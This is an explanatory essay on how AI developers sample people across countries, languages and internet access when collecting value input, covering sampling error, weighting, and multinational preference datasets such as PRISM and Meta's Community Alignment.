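# Sampling people across countries, languages and levels of internet access for AI used worldwide

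## What it takes to sample people worldwide for AI

People in almost every country use the same few AI systems, and the companies that build them have started asking members of the public how the systems should behave. Value input means the answers and choices that a developer collects from people to shape or test a system. A developer can't ask everyone, so it asks a sample. How well the answers represent other people's views depends on how the developer chose that sample.

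In 2025, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries to judge a chatbot's answers on contested topics, as described in its *Collective alignment* (2025). About a third lived in the United States, and the others lived in Mexico, South Africa, the Netherlands, Chile, the UK, India, Kenya, Japan and elsewhere. Each person ranked four possible replies to each of 5 to 20 prompts. Participants had to read English but could explain their rankings in their own language. OpenAI then used the rankings to revise its rules for how its models behave.

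OpenAI's English requirement excluded people such as a farmer in Bihar who reads only Hindi. They were excluded before any ranking began, so their preferences could not change the rules. The requirement presumably had a practical reason, since the prompts and replies were in English, but OpenAI lists it as a limitation and a source of selection bias.

### How public input reaches a model

*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) argues that the public could have a say at nearly every stage of building a model, from the choice of data to adjustments after release. In practice, people's values enter mainly through preference datasets, written rules and evaluation.

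Developers use preference datasets, which record people's choices or ratings among AI responses, directly in training. In a common format, a person sees one prompt with two responses and marks the better one. The developer then adjusts the model to produce the preferred kind of response more often, usually with the help of a second model trained to predict which response people would pick. The effect can be large. According to *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, labellers preferred the answers of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained this way, to those of GPT-3, a model more than a hundred times larger. InstructGPT's human feedback came from about 40 people, most of them English speakers. Small pools are common. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, cite a safety dataset from Peking University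 that relied on 28 in-house annotators. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) compares building a preference dataset to conducting a survey, and recommends defining the target population, setting quotas and recruiting through several channels.

Public input can also change the written rules that a company trains its models to follow. OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls the one for its Claude models a constitution. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) report in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* that developers around the world now publish similar documents. OpenAI staff train models towards the behaviour in the Model Spec and then test how far the models comply, according to the company's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026).

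In an early attempt at public input, Anthropic had about 1,000 American adults vote on rules for a chatbot or propose new ones. The exercise produced the *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023), and *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes the method for using such input in training.

OpenAI's 2025 exercise used participants' views less directly. The company built a model that ranked the same four replies according to the Model Spec, and found that people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. A reasoning model and a researcher separately drafted rule changes based on those disagreements. After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some changes, postponed others and rejected the rest. It did not take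 the final proposals back to the participants.

Finally, researchers use surveys to evaluate models. They put a survey question to a model many times and compare the spread of its answers with the spread among people. They often use the World Values Survey, which asks people about religion, politics and social norms. Its 2017–2022 wave holds answers from 93,728 people in 64 countries, according to *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026). *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) used that wave to test four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 101 questions in seven languages. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) cites evidence that models' answers shift when researchers rephrase the question or the answer options. Gaps in the human sample also make the results less reliable, because a model can score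 well by matching only the people whom the interviewers reached.

### The vocabulary of sampling

A survey about Covid-19 illustrates the terms and, unlike most surveys, can be checked against an official count. In 2021, Facebook users in India reported whether they had received a first dose of vaccine, while the government kept its own record of first doses. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (Yang, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) compared the two.

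The target population, the people a sample should support conclusions about, was all Indian adults. The sampling frame, the list or procedure researchers can use to select people, consisted of adults active on Facebook, about 40% of Indian adults. Everyone else fell into the coverage gap, the part of the target population that the frame cannot reach. Many people inside a frame also never respond. Women were 48% of Indian adults, 24% of Facebook's active adult users in India, and 16% of respondents.

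In a probability sample, every member of the frame has a known, non-zero chance of selection, as when a computer dials numbers at random from a complete list. An opt-in online panel is a pool of people who signed up to take paid online studies, and the chance that a given person ended up in it is unknown. AI developers use such panels, which are quick and cheap. For its first poll of the American public, Anthropic (2026) surveyed 51,993 people from the online panel of the polling firm YouGov. The design included quotas (fixed numbers of respondents to recruit from each group) for age, gender, education, and race or ethnicity within each state. Quotas ensure that each group is represented in the sample, but they don't control which members of the group take part.

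A weight is a number that makes a respondent count for more or less, so that the sample matches known population shares. For example, a sample of 1,000 people with the gender split of the Indian Facebook survey has 840 men and 160 women. If the population is 52% men and 48% women, each woman gets a weight of 0.48 ÷ 0.16 = 3, and each man gets a weight of 0.52 ÷ 0.84, or about 0.62. If half the men and three-quarters of the women prefer the more cautious of two chatbot answers, 420 men and 120 women choose it, which is 54% of the sample. With weights, the figure is 0.52 × 50% + 0.48 × 75% = 62%.

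Weighting works only if the 160 women resemble the women who never answered. If they are richer and more comfortable online, the weight triples the influence of an unusual group. If a group has nobody in the sample, there are no answers to multiply, and *The Global Representativeness Index* (Hadfield, 2026) treats such gaps as impossible to fix by weighting. The actual weights in India accounted for age and gender but still raised women to only 34% of the sample, possibly because the gender on a Facebook profile often differed from the one people gave in the survey. Weights also don't account for characteristics left out of them. The Indian weights left out education, and people with a college education made up 74% of the weighted sample but 13% of Indian adults.

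### Error that shrinks and error that stays

Sampling error comes from chance in which people are selected, and it shrinks as the sample grows. For a simple random sample of n people who split about evenly on a question, the 95% margin of error is roughly 1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ n). That is 3.1 percentage points for 1,000 people, and quadrupling the sample halves the margin. If those 1,000 people are spread across many countries, the margin within each country is much larger. About two-thirds of OpenAI's participants lived in 18 countries, with fewer than 40 in each on average, and even a random sample of 40 people would have a margin of more than 15 points.

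Coverage error arises when the people outside the frame differ from those inside it. Selection error arises when some people inside the frame are more likely to take part than others, and that likelihood is correlated with their answers. Neither error goes away when more people answer. In India, the Facebook survey drew about 25,000 responses a week and overstated the share of adults with a first vaccine dose by 37 points on average. A phone survey with a probability design and about 2,700 responses a week was off by 14 points. Yang and colleagues calculate that in a typical week a simple random sample of two people would have been as accurate as the Facebook survey. A simple random sample of nine would have matched the phone survey.

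A formula by the statistician Xiao-Li Meng explains how so large a survey can do so badly:

error = ρ × √((N − n) ÷ n) × σ

N is the size of the population and n is the size of the sample. σ is the standard deviation of the answer across the population, and ρ is the correlation between a person's answer and whether that person ends up in the sample. Random selection keeps ρ close to zero. For the Facebook survey, the median ρ was only 0.004, but the median of the middle term was 224. σ is about 0.4 when a fifth of adults have had a dose, so the product is 0.36, or 36 points. The phone survey had fewer respondents and therefore a larger middle term, 588, but its ρ was only 0.0005, so the product is about 12 points. Taking more people from the same skewed source does not help, because ρ rises as the middle term falls.

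American data support the same conclusion. *Causal Modeling to Mitigate Selection Bias and Unmeasured Confounding* discusses a comparison from *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021), in which two very large surveys overstated vaccine uptake up to May 2021 by 14% and 17%, while a much smaller survey with a different design overstated it by 5%. Vaccination is only one topic, but Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* bases its finding on 28 benchmarks, on subjects from voting to health, in six online surveys with 29,937 American adults. A literature summary by the polling firm Langer Research (2026) concludes that statistical adjustments such as weighting do not consistently make opt-in surveys more accurate.

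A skewed sample can still be useful for measuring differences. Yang and colleagues found that the Facebook surveys were more accurate on changes over time than on the overall rate. In the United States, they were also more accurate on the difference between women and men. Subtracting one skewed figure from another cancels part of the bias.

No official count exists for values, though, such as how many people prefer the cautious answer. A developer whose sample was off by 37 points would therefore not notice, and with 25,000 respondents it could publish a very narrow margin of error. The margin in Anthropic's American poll, ±0.6 points nationally, likewise covers only sampling error. The poll reached internet users aged 16 and over, and its weights extend the result to all residents of that age. Online people of the same state, age, gender, education and race therefore represent Americans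 who are offline.

### Why the world is harder than one country

In a single rich country, an organiser can often draw on a near-complete list of postal addresses and a recent census. No such list covers the whole world, so a worldwide sample has to combine national sampling frames, each with its own gaps. Hadfield adds that probability sampling in many countries at once needs coordinated fieldwork under very different national conditions.

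The population figures behind quotas and weights are uneven too. Lower-income countries hold censuses less often because of the cost, according to the UN Population Division (2025). Intelpoint reports that twelve African countries have gone at least a decade without completing a new census. The oldest counts include Nigeria's, from March 2006, and the Democratic Republic of Congo's, from 1984. Even the most recent round of censuses failed to count one in three Africans, according to an estimate cited by WorldPop, a population-mapping group. The careful phone survey in India also had to weight its 2021 answers partly to a census from 2011.

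People speak thousands of languages, and a survey in ten or twenty of them excludes everyone who speaks only the others. Internet access also varies between countries. Facebook's active users made up 87% of American adults in 2021 but 40% in India, so recruiting through Facebook reaches nearly a cross-section of adults in the United States and an educated, mostly male minority in India. A difference between the two countries' answers may therefore reflect who was online in each. Countries also have different laws on consent, sending personal data abroad and who may run a survey.

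Covering many countries and languages does not by itself solve the problems of sampling people worldwide. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* drew on interviews in 159 countries and 70 languages, a range few surveys come close to, but everyone interviewed already used Claude.

### The decisions, in order

An organiser who can run 1,000 interviews has to make the following decisions, in roughly this order. The organiser will have to revisit some earlier decisions, for example when a chosen country turns out to have no usable panel.

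1. Whom should the sample represent? The candidates include the system's users, the general public, and people whom it affects at second hand, such as the patients of a doctor who takes notes with it, an example from Ziems and colleagues.
2. Will existing material do? Multinational preference datasets already hold many people's judgements, and global survey programmes offer both data and a model to copy.
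3. Which countries come in, and how many of the interviews does each one get?
4. Can online panels supply the people, above all in lower-income countries, and whom do they supply there?
5. How will the survey reach people who do not use the internet? If it will not, the organiser has to narrow the target population and say so.
6. In which languages can people take part?
7. Do the questions mean the same thing in every language and country?
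8. Does a community already collect data on its own language and values, and on what terms would it share them?
9. How closely does the finished sample match the population that the organiser chose at the start?
10. Which conclusions can a sample of this size and make-up support?

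## Deciding whom the sample should represent

Suppose a developer has to decide how its chatbot should reply when someone asks whether to stop taking a prescribed medicine. It could consult the people who use the chatbot, everyone affected by such replies, all adults, or the people who will probably use the chatbot in a few years. These groups overlap, but they differ in where their members live and how much they know about AI. The developer has to choose one as the target population before setting quotas, because the quotas are meant to match that population's make-up.

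### Four possible target populations

Current users know how the system behaves, and its rules affect them directly. They are also easy to sample, because the developer can pick at random from its list of accounts, which is about as close to a complete sampling frame as a worldwide survey ever gets. But the developer's earlier choices helped determine who is on the list. A chatbot that writes poor Hausa attracts few people who speak only Hausa, so a survey of its users will find few complaints about its Hausa. People who tried the chatbot and gave up on it are missing too.

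AI systems also affect people who don't use them, such as job applicants whose CVs an employer ranks with AI. Under what political theorists call the all-affected principle, these people should have a say. Unlike dissatisfied chatbot users, who can switch to another chatbot, applicants can't choose which system the employer uses. It is hard to work out who counts as affected, because many affected people don't know that AI was involved, nobody keeps a list of them, and the group changes with the question. The philosopher Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that the principle, followed consistently, would give almost everyone a vote on almost everything. It works best for a narrow use where the affected people can be identified, such as a note-taking tool in one hospital, which can list its patients.

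Choosing all adults avoids the boundary problem. Governments count adults, though unevenly, and adults include most users and most affected people, but not teenagers, many of whom use chatbots. There is some evidence that people who have never used AI can have informed opinions about it, contrary to the usual objection to including them. In *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, Lau and Nugroho describe test interviews that the polling firm Gallup held with 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and the UK. Many who had heard of AI but didn't use it gave reasoned answers, and one non-user in India explained that AI tools improve as they receive more training data.

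Forty-eight interviews are too few for firm conclusions, so Gallup is waiting for its 2026 World Poll, which asks about AI in more than 140 countries. People who have never heard of AI are harder to survey, and Gallup doesn't ask them about use or attitudes. An organiser could still describe a situation to them, such as a patient who wants to stop taking a medicine, and ask what a good adviser would say.

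The argument for representing future users is that a rule written today will also govern them, and there may be many. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) reports that 15.1% of the world's people aged 15 to 64 used generative AI in the first half of 2025. Microsoft's estimate for the second quarter of 2026 was 18.8%, according to the Chinese news report *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). In South Korea, the share rose from 25.9% to 40.6% over the same period.

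Future users can't be sampled directly, so the organiser has to forecast who they will be. That depends partly on which languages the developer chooses to improve. Microsoft attributes some of Asia's rapid growth in AI use to models' better performance in local languages. Non-users who expect to start soon are a workable substitute, although their opinions may change once they have used the system.

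### Where the users are

Microsoft's second-quarter estimates put the rate of AI use at 28.8% in the Global North (roughly, the richer countries) and 16.2% in the Global South. Most AI users still live in the South because its population is far larger. The two rates and the world average together imply that it has nearly seven in ten of the users.

Differences between countries are much larger. In the first quarter of 2026, Microsoft put the share at 63.4% in Singapore, 47.8% in France, 31.3% in the United States, 17.6% in India, 7.6% in Ethiopia and 5.7% in Cambodia.

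These are estimates from a model, and some are rough. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) explains that Microsoft observes use mainly on Windows desktops and tablets and scales up the results to cover phones. It counts anyone who visited one of 19 AI tools at least once during the period. Where it has too little data on a country, it fills in a regional average, which Our World in Data notes is common in Sub-Saharan Africa. Nigeria's figure, 10.1%, is identical to those for Ghana, Mali and nine other West African countries, so it is almost certainly a regional average and can't support a precise quota for Nigeria.

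Microsoft's coverage is also limited in Russia, Iran and parts of China. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their chatbots in these three countries, which have about a fifth of the world's population. Microsoft counts users of Chinese and Russian tools, such as DeepSeek, ERNIE Bot and GigaChat, so a person in Shanghai who can't sign up for ChatGPT can still count as an AI user. A survey of official ChatGPT or Claude users excludes that person by design.

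Use of a single product can be far more concentrated than use of AI in general. Anthropic divides each country's share of Claude use by its share of the working-age population, so a score of 1 means average use. In September 2025, Singapore scored 4.6, Canada 2.9, Indonesia 0.36, India 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2. Singapore therefore used Claude 23 times as much as Nigeria per working-age person. By July 2026, Australia led with a score above 6 (Tarre, 2026, *Australia tops Claude usage per capita, Anthropic says*). Anthropic (2026) found that differences in adoption between countries largely follow GDP per head.

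### Dividing 1,000 places

An organiser with 1,000 places for India, the United States, Indonesia, Brazil and Nigeria could divide them in proportion to population, number of AI users, or use of one product. The table shows all three. For population, it uses rounded United Nations estimates for ages 15 to 64 instead of all adults, because Microsoft's rates cover the same ages.

Places can be divided among countries in proportion to their number of AI users, which is each country's population multiplied by the share who use AI. India has 1,000 million people aged 15 to 64, and 17.6% of them use AI, which gives 176 million users. The five countries have about 314 million users in total, so India gets 176 ÷ 314, or 56%, of the places.

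*Where people use Claude AI the most* (Wanyoike, 2026) reports that the United States accounted for 21.6% of worldwide Claude use in 2025, India for 7.2% and Brazil for 3.7%. Anthropic's scores and the population figures imply shares of about 1.9% for Indonesia and 0.7% for Nigeria.

| Country | People aged 15–64 (millions) | Share using AI | Places by population | Places by AI users | Places by Claude use |
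|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1,000 | 17.6% | 590 | 560 | 205 |
| United States | 220 | 31.3% | 130 | 219 | 616 |
| Indonesia | 195 | 14.1% | 115 | 88 | 53 |
| Brazil | 150 | 19.1% | 88 | 91 | 106 |
| Nigeria | 130 | 10.1% | 77 | 42 | 20 |

The choice of whom to represent can reverse a result. For example, 70% of people in India, 40% in the United States and 50% in the other three countries might prefer the more cautious of two chatbot answers. That answer would win with just over 60% of the vote if the organiser allocated places in the sample by population, and with 59% if they used the number of AI users. It would lose with 48% if they used Claude use.

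That example assumes that users and non-users in a country think alike, and they may not. India gets nearly as many places when they are allocated by number of AI users (560) as by population (590), but different people would fill them. About 486 of the 590 would go to people who don't use AI, while all 560 would go to people who do. Across the five countries, a sample of all adults would contain about 185 AI users and 815 non-users.

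I think all adults are usually the better target for a survey on rules that a general-purpose chatbot applies to everyone, as long as the survey also records who uses AI. The organiser can then report users and non-users separately.

With only 185 users, the margin of error for that group would be about 7 points. Recruiting 500 users and 500 non-users instead, and weighting them to their shares of the population, narrows the users' margin to 4.4 points and widens the margin for all adults only from 3.1 to about 3.7.

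### Anthropic's interviews with its own users

Anthropic held the worldwide interviews mentioned earlier over one week in December 2025, inviting everyone with a Claude.ai account to talk about their hopes and fears for AI. Claude conducted the interviews, asking a fixed list of questions and improvising follow-ups. 80,508 people took part, and Claude then sorted their answers into categories.

The interviews covered things that only users can report. Teachers and academics were 2.5 to 3 times as likely as the average respondent to say they had seen AI weaken people's thinking, presumably their students'. People who valued emotional support from AI were three times as likely as others to fear becoming dependent on it. A developer that wants to know how its product affects its users should ask them, and few surveys have included as many users as this one.

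But the respondents don't resemble the world's population. Nearly half lived in North America (about 23,000) or Western Europe (about 15,000). South Asia has about a quarter of the world's people, but only about 5,000 respondents lived there. About 2,000 lived in Sub-Saharan Africa, fewer than in the UK alone, which had 3,219 according to Sim.

Anthropic acknowledges that the respondents were active users who had already found Claude worth using. They were also not a random sample of users, since anyone with an account could volunteer. Anthropic also points out that the interviewer asked about hopes first and then about developments that would go against them, which may have encouraged people to dwell on the positive.

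These limits matter most for comparisons between regions. Overall, 67% of respondents viewed AI positively, and no country fell below 60%. In Sub-Saharan Africa, 18% had no concerns about AI, compared with 8% in North America. Anthropic suggests several explanations: people in poorer countries may see new technology as a way to become better off, AI may not yet have reached their workplaces, or Claude's users there may be unusually keen early adopters. Separating the last explanation from the others would require interviews with non-users in the same countries.

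Anthropic's next survey drew a random sample of Claude users, but the results depended on who answered and who stayed in the analysis. Anthropic (2026) linked about 9,700 respondents to their usage records and dropped anyone with fewer than five sessions. Women made up 12% of those who remained. About 30% worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of American workers. The company says the survey doesn't represent the general population. It wouldn't represent the users of every chatbot either. In OpenAI's 2025 study of ChatGPT, slightly more than half of the users whose first names suggested a gender had typically feminine names.

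### Resembling people and speaking for them

So far, "represent" has meant "resemble", but it has other meanings, and people who run surveys often shift between them. Kyla Chasalow and Karen Levy (2021) list several in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, such as being typical of a group, matching its proportions, and including a wide range of people. They also discuss the authority the word confers. A company that calls its sample representative may mean only that the ages and genders match a census, but a reader can easily take it to mean that the public has been consulted.

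The political theorist Hanna Pitkin distinguished the main meanings of representation in *The Concept of Representation* (1967). In descriptive representation, the representative resembles the people represented. In formal representation, people authorise someone to act for them and can later hold that person to account, by demanding an explanation or removing them. In symbolic representation, someone stands for a group as a flag stands for a country. Substantive representation means acting in people's interests and being responsive to them.

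A survey can achieve descriptive representation without any of the other kinds of representation. For example, a 40-year-old trader in Kano, in northern Nigeria, might fill a place in a worldwide sample. Her answers may help to estimate what similar Nigerians think, but those Nigerians didn't choose her, don't know her name and can't replace her if they dislike her answers. She hasn't promised to look after their interests, and nobody asked her to. The organiser wrote the questions, and the developer will decide what to do with the results. Interviewing a million more people would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't change any of this.

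Hadfield's index scores samples on the principle of "one person, one unit". Hadfield also questions whose views lay behind the "global perspectives" claimed for UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics. Better sampling could answer that complaint, but it couldn't give the participants a mandate from anyone.

Surveys can even show that the public doesn't give companies the authority to decide for it. In the American poll described earlier, Anthropic found that only 15% of Americans trust AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, so a company can't treat a well-built sample of them as permission.

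Even a representative sample needs another source of authority for its recommendations. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly of 2016 to 2018 had a chair and 99 members, whom a polling company recruited to match the adult population. Parliament set up the assembly and gave it its questions. After the assembly recommended changing the constitutional ban on abortion, a parliamentary committee considered the proposal, and voters approved the change in a 2018 referendum. The authority came from parliament and the voters, and no worldwide parliament or electorate exists to give a sample's recommendations about a chatbot the same authority.

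Some critics see global consultation as a substitute for sharing power. Sherry Arnstein made the general argument in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), which ranks forms of participation by how much control citizens gain. She put consultation on the middle rungs, under "tokenism", because people who give their opinions have no assurance that anyone will act on them. Mona Sloane and colleagues applied a similar argument to AI in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020). They warned of "participation-washing", in which a company uses people's involvement to make a project look more legitimate than it is. On this view, a better sample could make matters worse by making the company's decision harder to criticise.

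The reply is that developers will write rules for their systems whether or not they consult anyone, and it is better for them to ask people their views than to guess. OpenAI's exercise gives this some support, since it led to rule changes that staff might not have thought of on their own.

That is a good argument for asking people, but it doesn't answer the critics' complaint about who decides, because OpenAI kept the final decision to itself. A developer can become more accountable by announcing beforehand which decision the survey will inform and what result would change it, and by explaining afterwards why it rejected any popular proposal. Giving people power over the decision would require something like a binding vote or an outside body that can overrule the company.

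## Who is in the multinational preference datasets

An organiser who has chosen a target population should check whether existing data already covers it. Since 2023, four projects have collected judgements about AI from people in several countries and released the data for anyone to reuse.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield et al., 2024) describes an academic project led from the University of Oxford, in which 1,500 people answered a survey about themselves and AI, and 1,396 of them then talked to chatbots and scored the answers. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2026) reports on Meta's Community Alignment, which consists of a survey of 15,000 people and a preference dataset from 3,603 separately hired annotators. The OpenAI exercise in which people ranked four replies also produced criteria for good answers, which were released in *CoVal*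 (Hitzig, Gordon et al., 2026).

The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, runs *Global Dialogues*, a series of online discussions about AI. Participants answer questions and vote on one another's answers instead of rating a chatbot's, so the results provide input on people's values but are not a preference dataset.

| Exercise | People | Source of participants | Where they live | Languages | Known skews |
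|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM (2023) | 1,500 | Prolific's online panel | 38 countries; 48% in the US or UK | English | 59% have a degree |
| Community Alignment survey | 15,000 | YouGov's online panel | US, France, Italy, Brazil, India (3,000 each) | English, French, Italian, Portuguese, Hindi | Online panel members only |
| Community Alignment annotators (2025) | 3,603 | A data-labelling company | The same five countries | The same five, with instructions in English | 69% of the Indians are men |
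| OpenAI's study and CoVal (2025) | About 1,000 | Opt-in recruitment | 19 countries; about a third in the US | English, with explanations in any native language | English readers only |
| Global Dialogues (since 2025) | About 1,000 per round | Prolific's online panel | 64 countries in Round 8 | Seven | 67% under 35 in Round 8 |

### How the participants got in

Kirk and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific, which has a large opt-in online panel. They looked for fluent English speakers who still lived in their country of birth. About 100,600 panel members qualified, 70% of them in the United States or the UK. To keep those two countries from dominating the sample, the researchers ran 33 recruitment studies, nearly all limited to a single country, and aimed to divide the participant slots outside the US and UK about equally among world regions.

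PRISM could recruit only where Prolific had members. All 6,584 eligible members in Africa lived in South Africa. Asia, excluding Israel, had only 32 eligible members, and PRISM ended up with 11 residents of Japan and 7 of South Korea. The "75 countries" in descriptions of PRISM are countries of birth. The sample includes 19 people born in Nigeria, nine in India and four in China, but no residents of any of these countries.

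Outside the US and UK, only seven countries had more than 20 participants in PRISM: South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Chile, Israel and Canada, with between 54 and 86 each. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) used PRISM to train a separate model of preferences for each country, and drew large numbers of comparisons from the same seven.

PRISM's samples match a census only in the US and UK, and only on age, gender and ethnicity. Even there, a few hundred people are too few to match combinations of these traits. Kirk and colleagues note that a sample of 300 matched to the census would include an average of only 0.83 Black women aged 18 to 24. Participants also needed a laptop or desktop computer, which excluded people who go online only by phone, as many do in India and much of Africa. As a result, PRISM has only 31 Muslims and 5 Hindus, though these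 groups make up about 40% of the world's population.

Meta chose fewer countries and more people in each. For the preference dataset, a labelling company hired annotators at $28 to $90 an hour, and Meta gave the company targets for age, gender, education and ethnicity. The targets mostly described each country's current users of generative AI rather than all adults.

The company missed the targets by a wide margin. People over 55 struggled with the software and needed help by video call. Education was the hardest to balance, partly because annotators had to read instructions and write explanations in English. Meta ran a second wave of recruitment for the groups the first had missed. Zhang and colleagues then selected a subset of 2,215 annotators whose age, gender and ethnicity roughly match their country's targets. They warn that even this subset is not fully representative, because it does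 not match the targets for education.

The YouGov survey came closer to a cross-section of each country, because its quotas also covered education and region. Its 15,000 participants did not contribute to the preference dataset, although Ziems and colleagues, for example, credit them with it. Anyone who trains a model of "Indian preferences" on the full dataset will be using mostly the choices of men who know some English.

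Global Dialogues sets quotas by region instead of by country. *How the Collective Intelligence Project is democratizing AI development* (Banks, 2025), Prolific's own account, describes the design. Each region's share of places matches its share of the world's population, so Southeast Asia, with 8.5%, gets 85 of 1,000 places. In regions where Prolific has many members, it also balances participants by country and sex. Elsewhere, people from any country in the region can take part until the places are filled. If a region fills slowly, Prolific's staff advertise the study again, message members directly and redistribute unfilled places.

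A region can therefore have the right number of participants but too many from some countries and too few from others. Indonesia has about four in ten of Southeast Asia's people, so its proportional share would be roughly 34 of the 85 places. Under the first-come rule, people from a smaller neighbour with more Prolific members could fill most of those places.

The organiser, the Collective Intelligence Project, describes the participants as "a representative sample of the globe" in *How the World Lives with AI*, its summary of seven rounds with more than 6,000 people. However, its report on the eighth round, *Built on Shared Knowledge*, says that the exercise is not a nationally representative poll and that participants are mostly young, urban and digitally engaged.

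The second description is more accurate. More than half of the 1,041 people in Round 8 used AI every day, both at work and at home, while Microsoft estimates that fewer than one in five working-age people worldwide use generative AI at all. The finding that 72% of participants say AI has improved their daily lives therefore mainly reflects the views of keen users. The organisers also publish a score for how closely each round's participants match the world's population, which a later section examines.

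### Does it matter who chooses?

PRISM offers the most direct evidence on whether a different sample would have changed the result. Kirk and colleagues asked each participant to have six conversations with language models: two about anything, two about something related to their values and two about something controversial. Up to four of 21 models answered the opening message, and the participant scored each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The model with the highest score then continued the conversation. The researchers ranked the models by how often each beat the others, then repeated the ranking for particular groups of participants.

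Some models' rankings varied widely depending on where participants were from. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans than overall. Compared with their overall rankings, a small Llama model from Meta ranked seven places lower among participants from Asia, and a small model from the French company Mistral ranked seven places higher among those from Africa.

These shifts may not reflect regional tastes, because the groups are small. PRISM has 60 participants born in Asia and 118 born in Africa, 91 of them in South Africa. PRISM also measured how much rankings change by chance, by repeatedly drawing 100 participants at random from the whole sample. The results varied so much that collective preference was spread fairly evenly among the ten best models. With only 60 participants, a model could easily move several places by chance.

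The topics participants choose also affect how models rank. One model, Zephyr, did well in conversations about controversial subjects and badly in open-ended ones, while Anthropic's Claude 2 did the opposite. Americans asked about abortion more often than participants from any other region. Participants in two regions could therefore have the same preferences but rank the models differently because they asked about different things. All 21 models are now obsolete, but the same problem would affect any study that lets participants choose the topic.

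In another experiment, Kirk and colleagues used the American and British samples to simulate a small group choosing a model for everyone. They drew a group, picked the model it scored highest on average, and calculated how satisfied everyone would be with that model. Some groups were random draws of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people. Others were 100 men, 100 white people or 100 people aged 45 or over. The researchers repeated each draw many times.

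Smaller groups were more likely to pick a model that the population liked less. In the American sample, all-male groups made worse choices for the population as a whole than mixed groups of the same size. The choices of all-white groups seemed to suit the population slightly better on average than those of representative groups, but they left non-white people worse off. A developer that checked only average satisfaction would have concluded that the all-white groups chose better.

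No choice of panel could have produced a model that most people preferred. When the most popular model in the American sample appeared with three others, it had a 45% chance of getting a participant's top score, compared with 25% if participants had picked at random. More than half the time, they preferred one of the other three, and it would have won even less often against all 20 rivals at once. A better sample helps a developer choose one default model for everyone, but many people will still want a different one.

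PRISM participants also wrote a few sentences on how an AI should behave. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) sorted all 1,500 answers by the values they mentioned. Truthfulness came up in 49% of them, and almost every other value in fewer than a quarter. People who asked for truthfulness meant different things by it. Some wanted sources, some wanted expert opinion, and some wanted the AI to voice unpopular views. People also disagreed outright on how human a chatbot should seem and how strict its safety limits should be.

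The low percentages may understate how many people care about the other values. The answers averaged 40 words, so people wrote down what came to mind first, and someone who didn't mention privacy may still want it. Sorting the answers also took some judgement, and two people who sorted them independently agreed only moderately. The disagreements between participants are better evidence than the percentages because they appear in the participants' own words.

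### When the answers on offer are all alike

Meta's survey tested whether chatbots already offer the range of answers that people want. Zhang and colleagues wrote 60 everyday requests, such as for travel ideas or help with a difficult conversation, and prepared four answers to each. One was the normal answer from Meta's Llama 3.3 model. The other three expressed different values. For most requests, one of these leaned toward one end of a scale of values, another toward the opposite end, and the third was balanced.

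The two main scales came from the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel, who derived them from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular-rational values. The other runs from survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which emphasise personal autonomy and tolerance. Each participant chose a favourite answer to 20 of the requests. The researchers gave an answer 1 point if it leaned towards secular-rational or self-expression values, 0.5 if it was balanced and 0 if it leaned towards traditional or survival values, then averaged each person's points on each scale.

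Preferences varied widely within each of the five countries but little between them. The researchers suspect this is because the requests were everyday rather than political. Inglehart and Welzel used questions about God, abortion and national pride, and found large differences between countries. For everyday requests, an organiser may therefore learn more by reaching a wider range of people in each country than by adding a sixth country. This may not be true of contested topics, the kind developers most often ask the public about.

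The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 models and had another model, GPT-4o, judge which values the answers expressed. In English, nearly all the models scored towards the secular-rational and self-expression ends of the scales. On at least one of the two scales, 59% of the people scored lower than every model, meaning they leaned further towards traditional or survival values.

The 41% figure, which is not the share of answers that people liked, comes from an analysis that leaves out the times participants chose the normal Llama answer. They chose it often: 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India. Llama's answer usually leaned the same way as one of the prepared answers, so including it would have given that side two of the four options. When the researchers did include those choices, people's scores moved towards self-expression,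 so the match with the models would probably have been higher than 41%. Many people in every country still leaned towards survival values.

This lack of variety limits what a developer can learn from even a perfect sample of people. Suppose a grieving person writes to a chatbot, and all four answers suggest rest, friends and therapy. A participant who wanted a mention of prayer still has to choose one of them. From her choice, the developer may learn that she prefers a warm tone or a shorter answer, but would learn nothing about religion, even after recruiting 1,000 more people like her.

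When a model wrote four answers independently, at least one expressed traditional values only 15% of the time, so participants with those values could show their preference in only about that share of comparisons. At least one answer expressed survival values 30% of the time. When Zhang and colleagues asked the model to write all four answers at once and make them represent diverse values, these figures rose to 60% for traditional values and 53% for survival values. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely.

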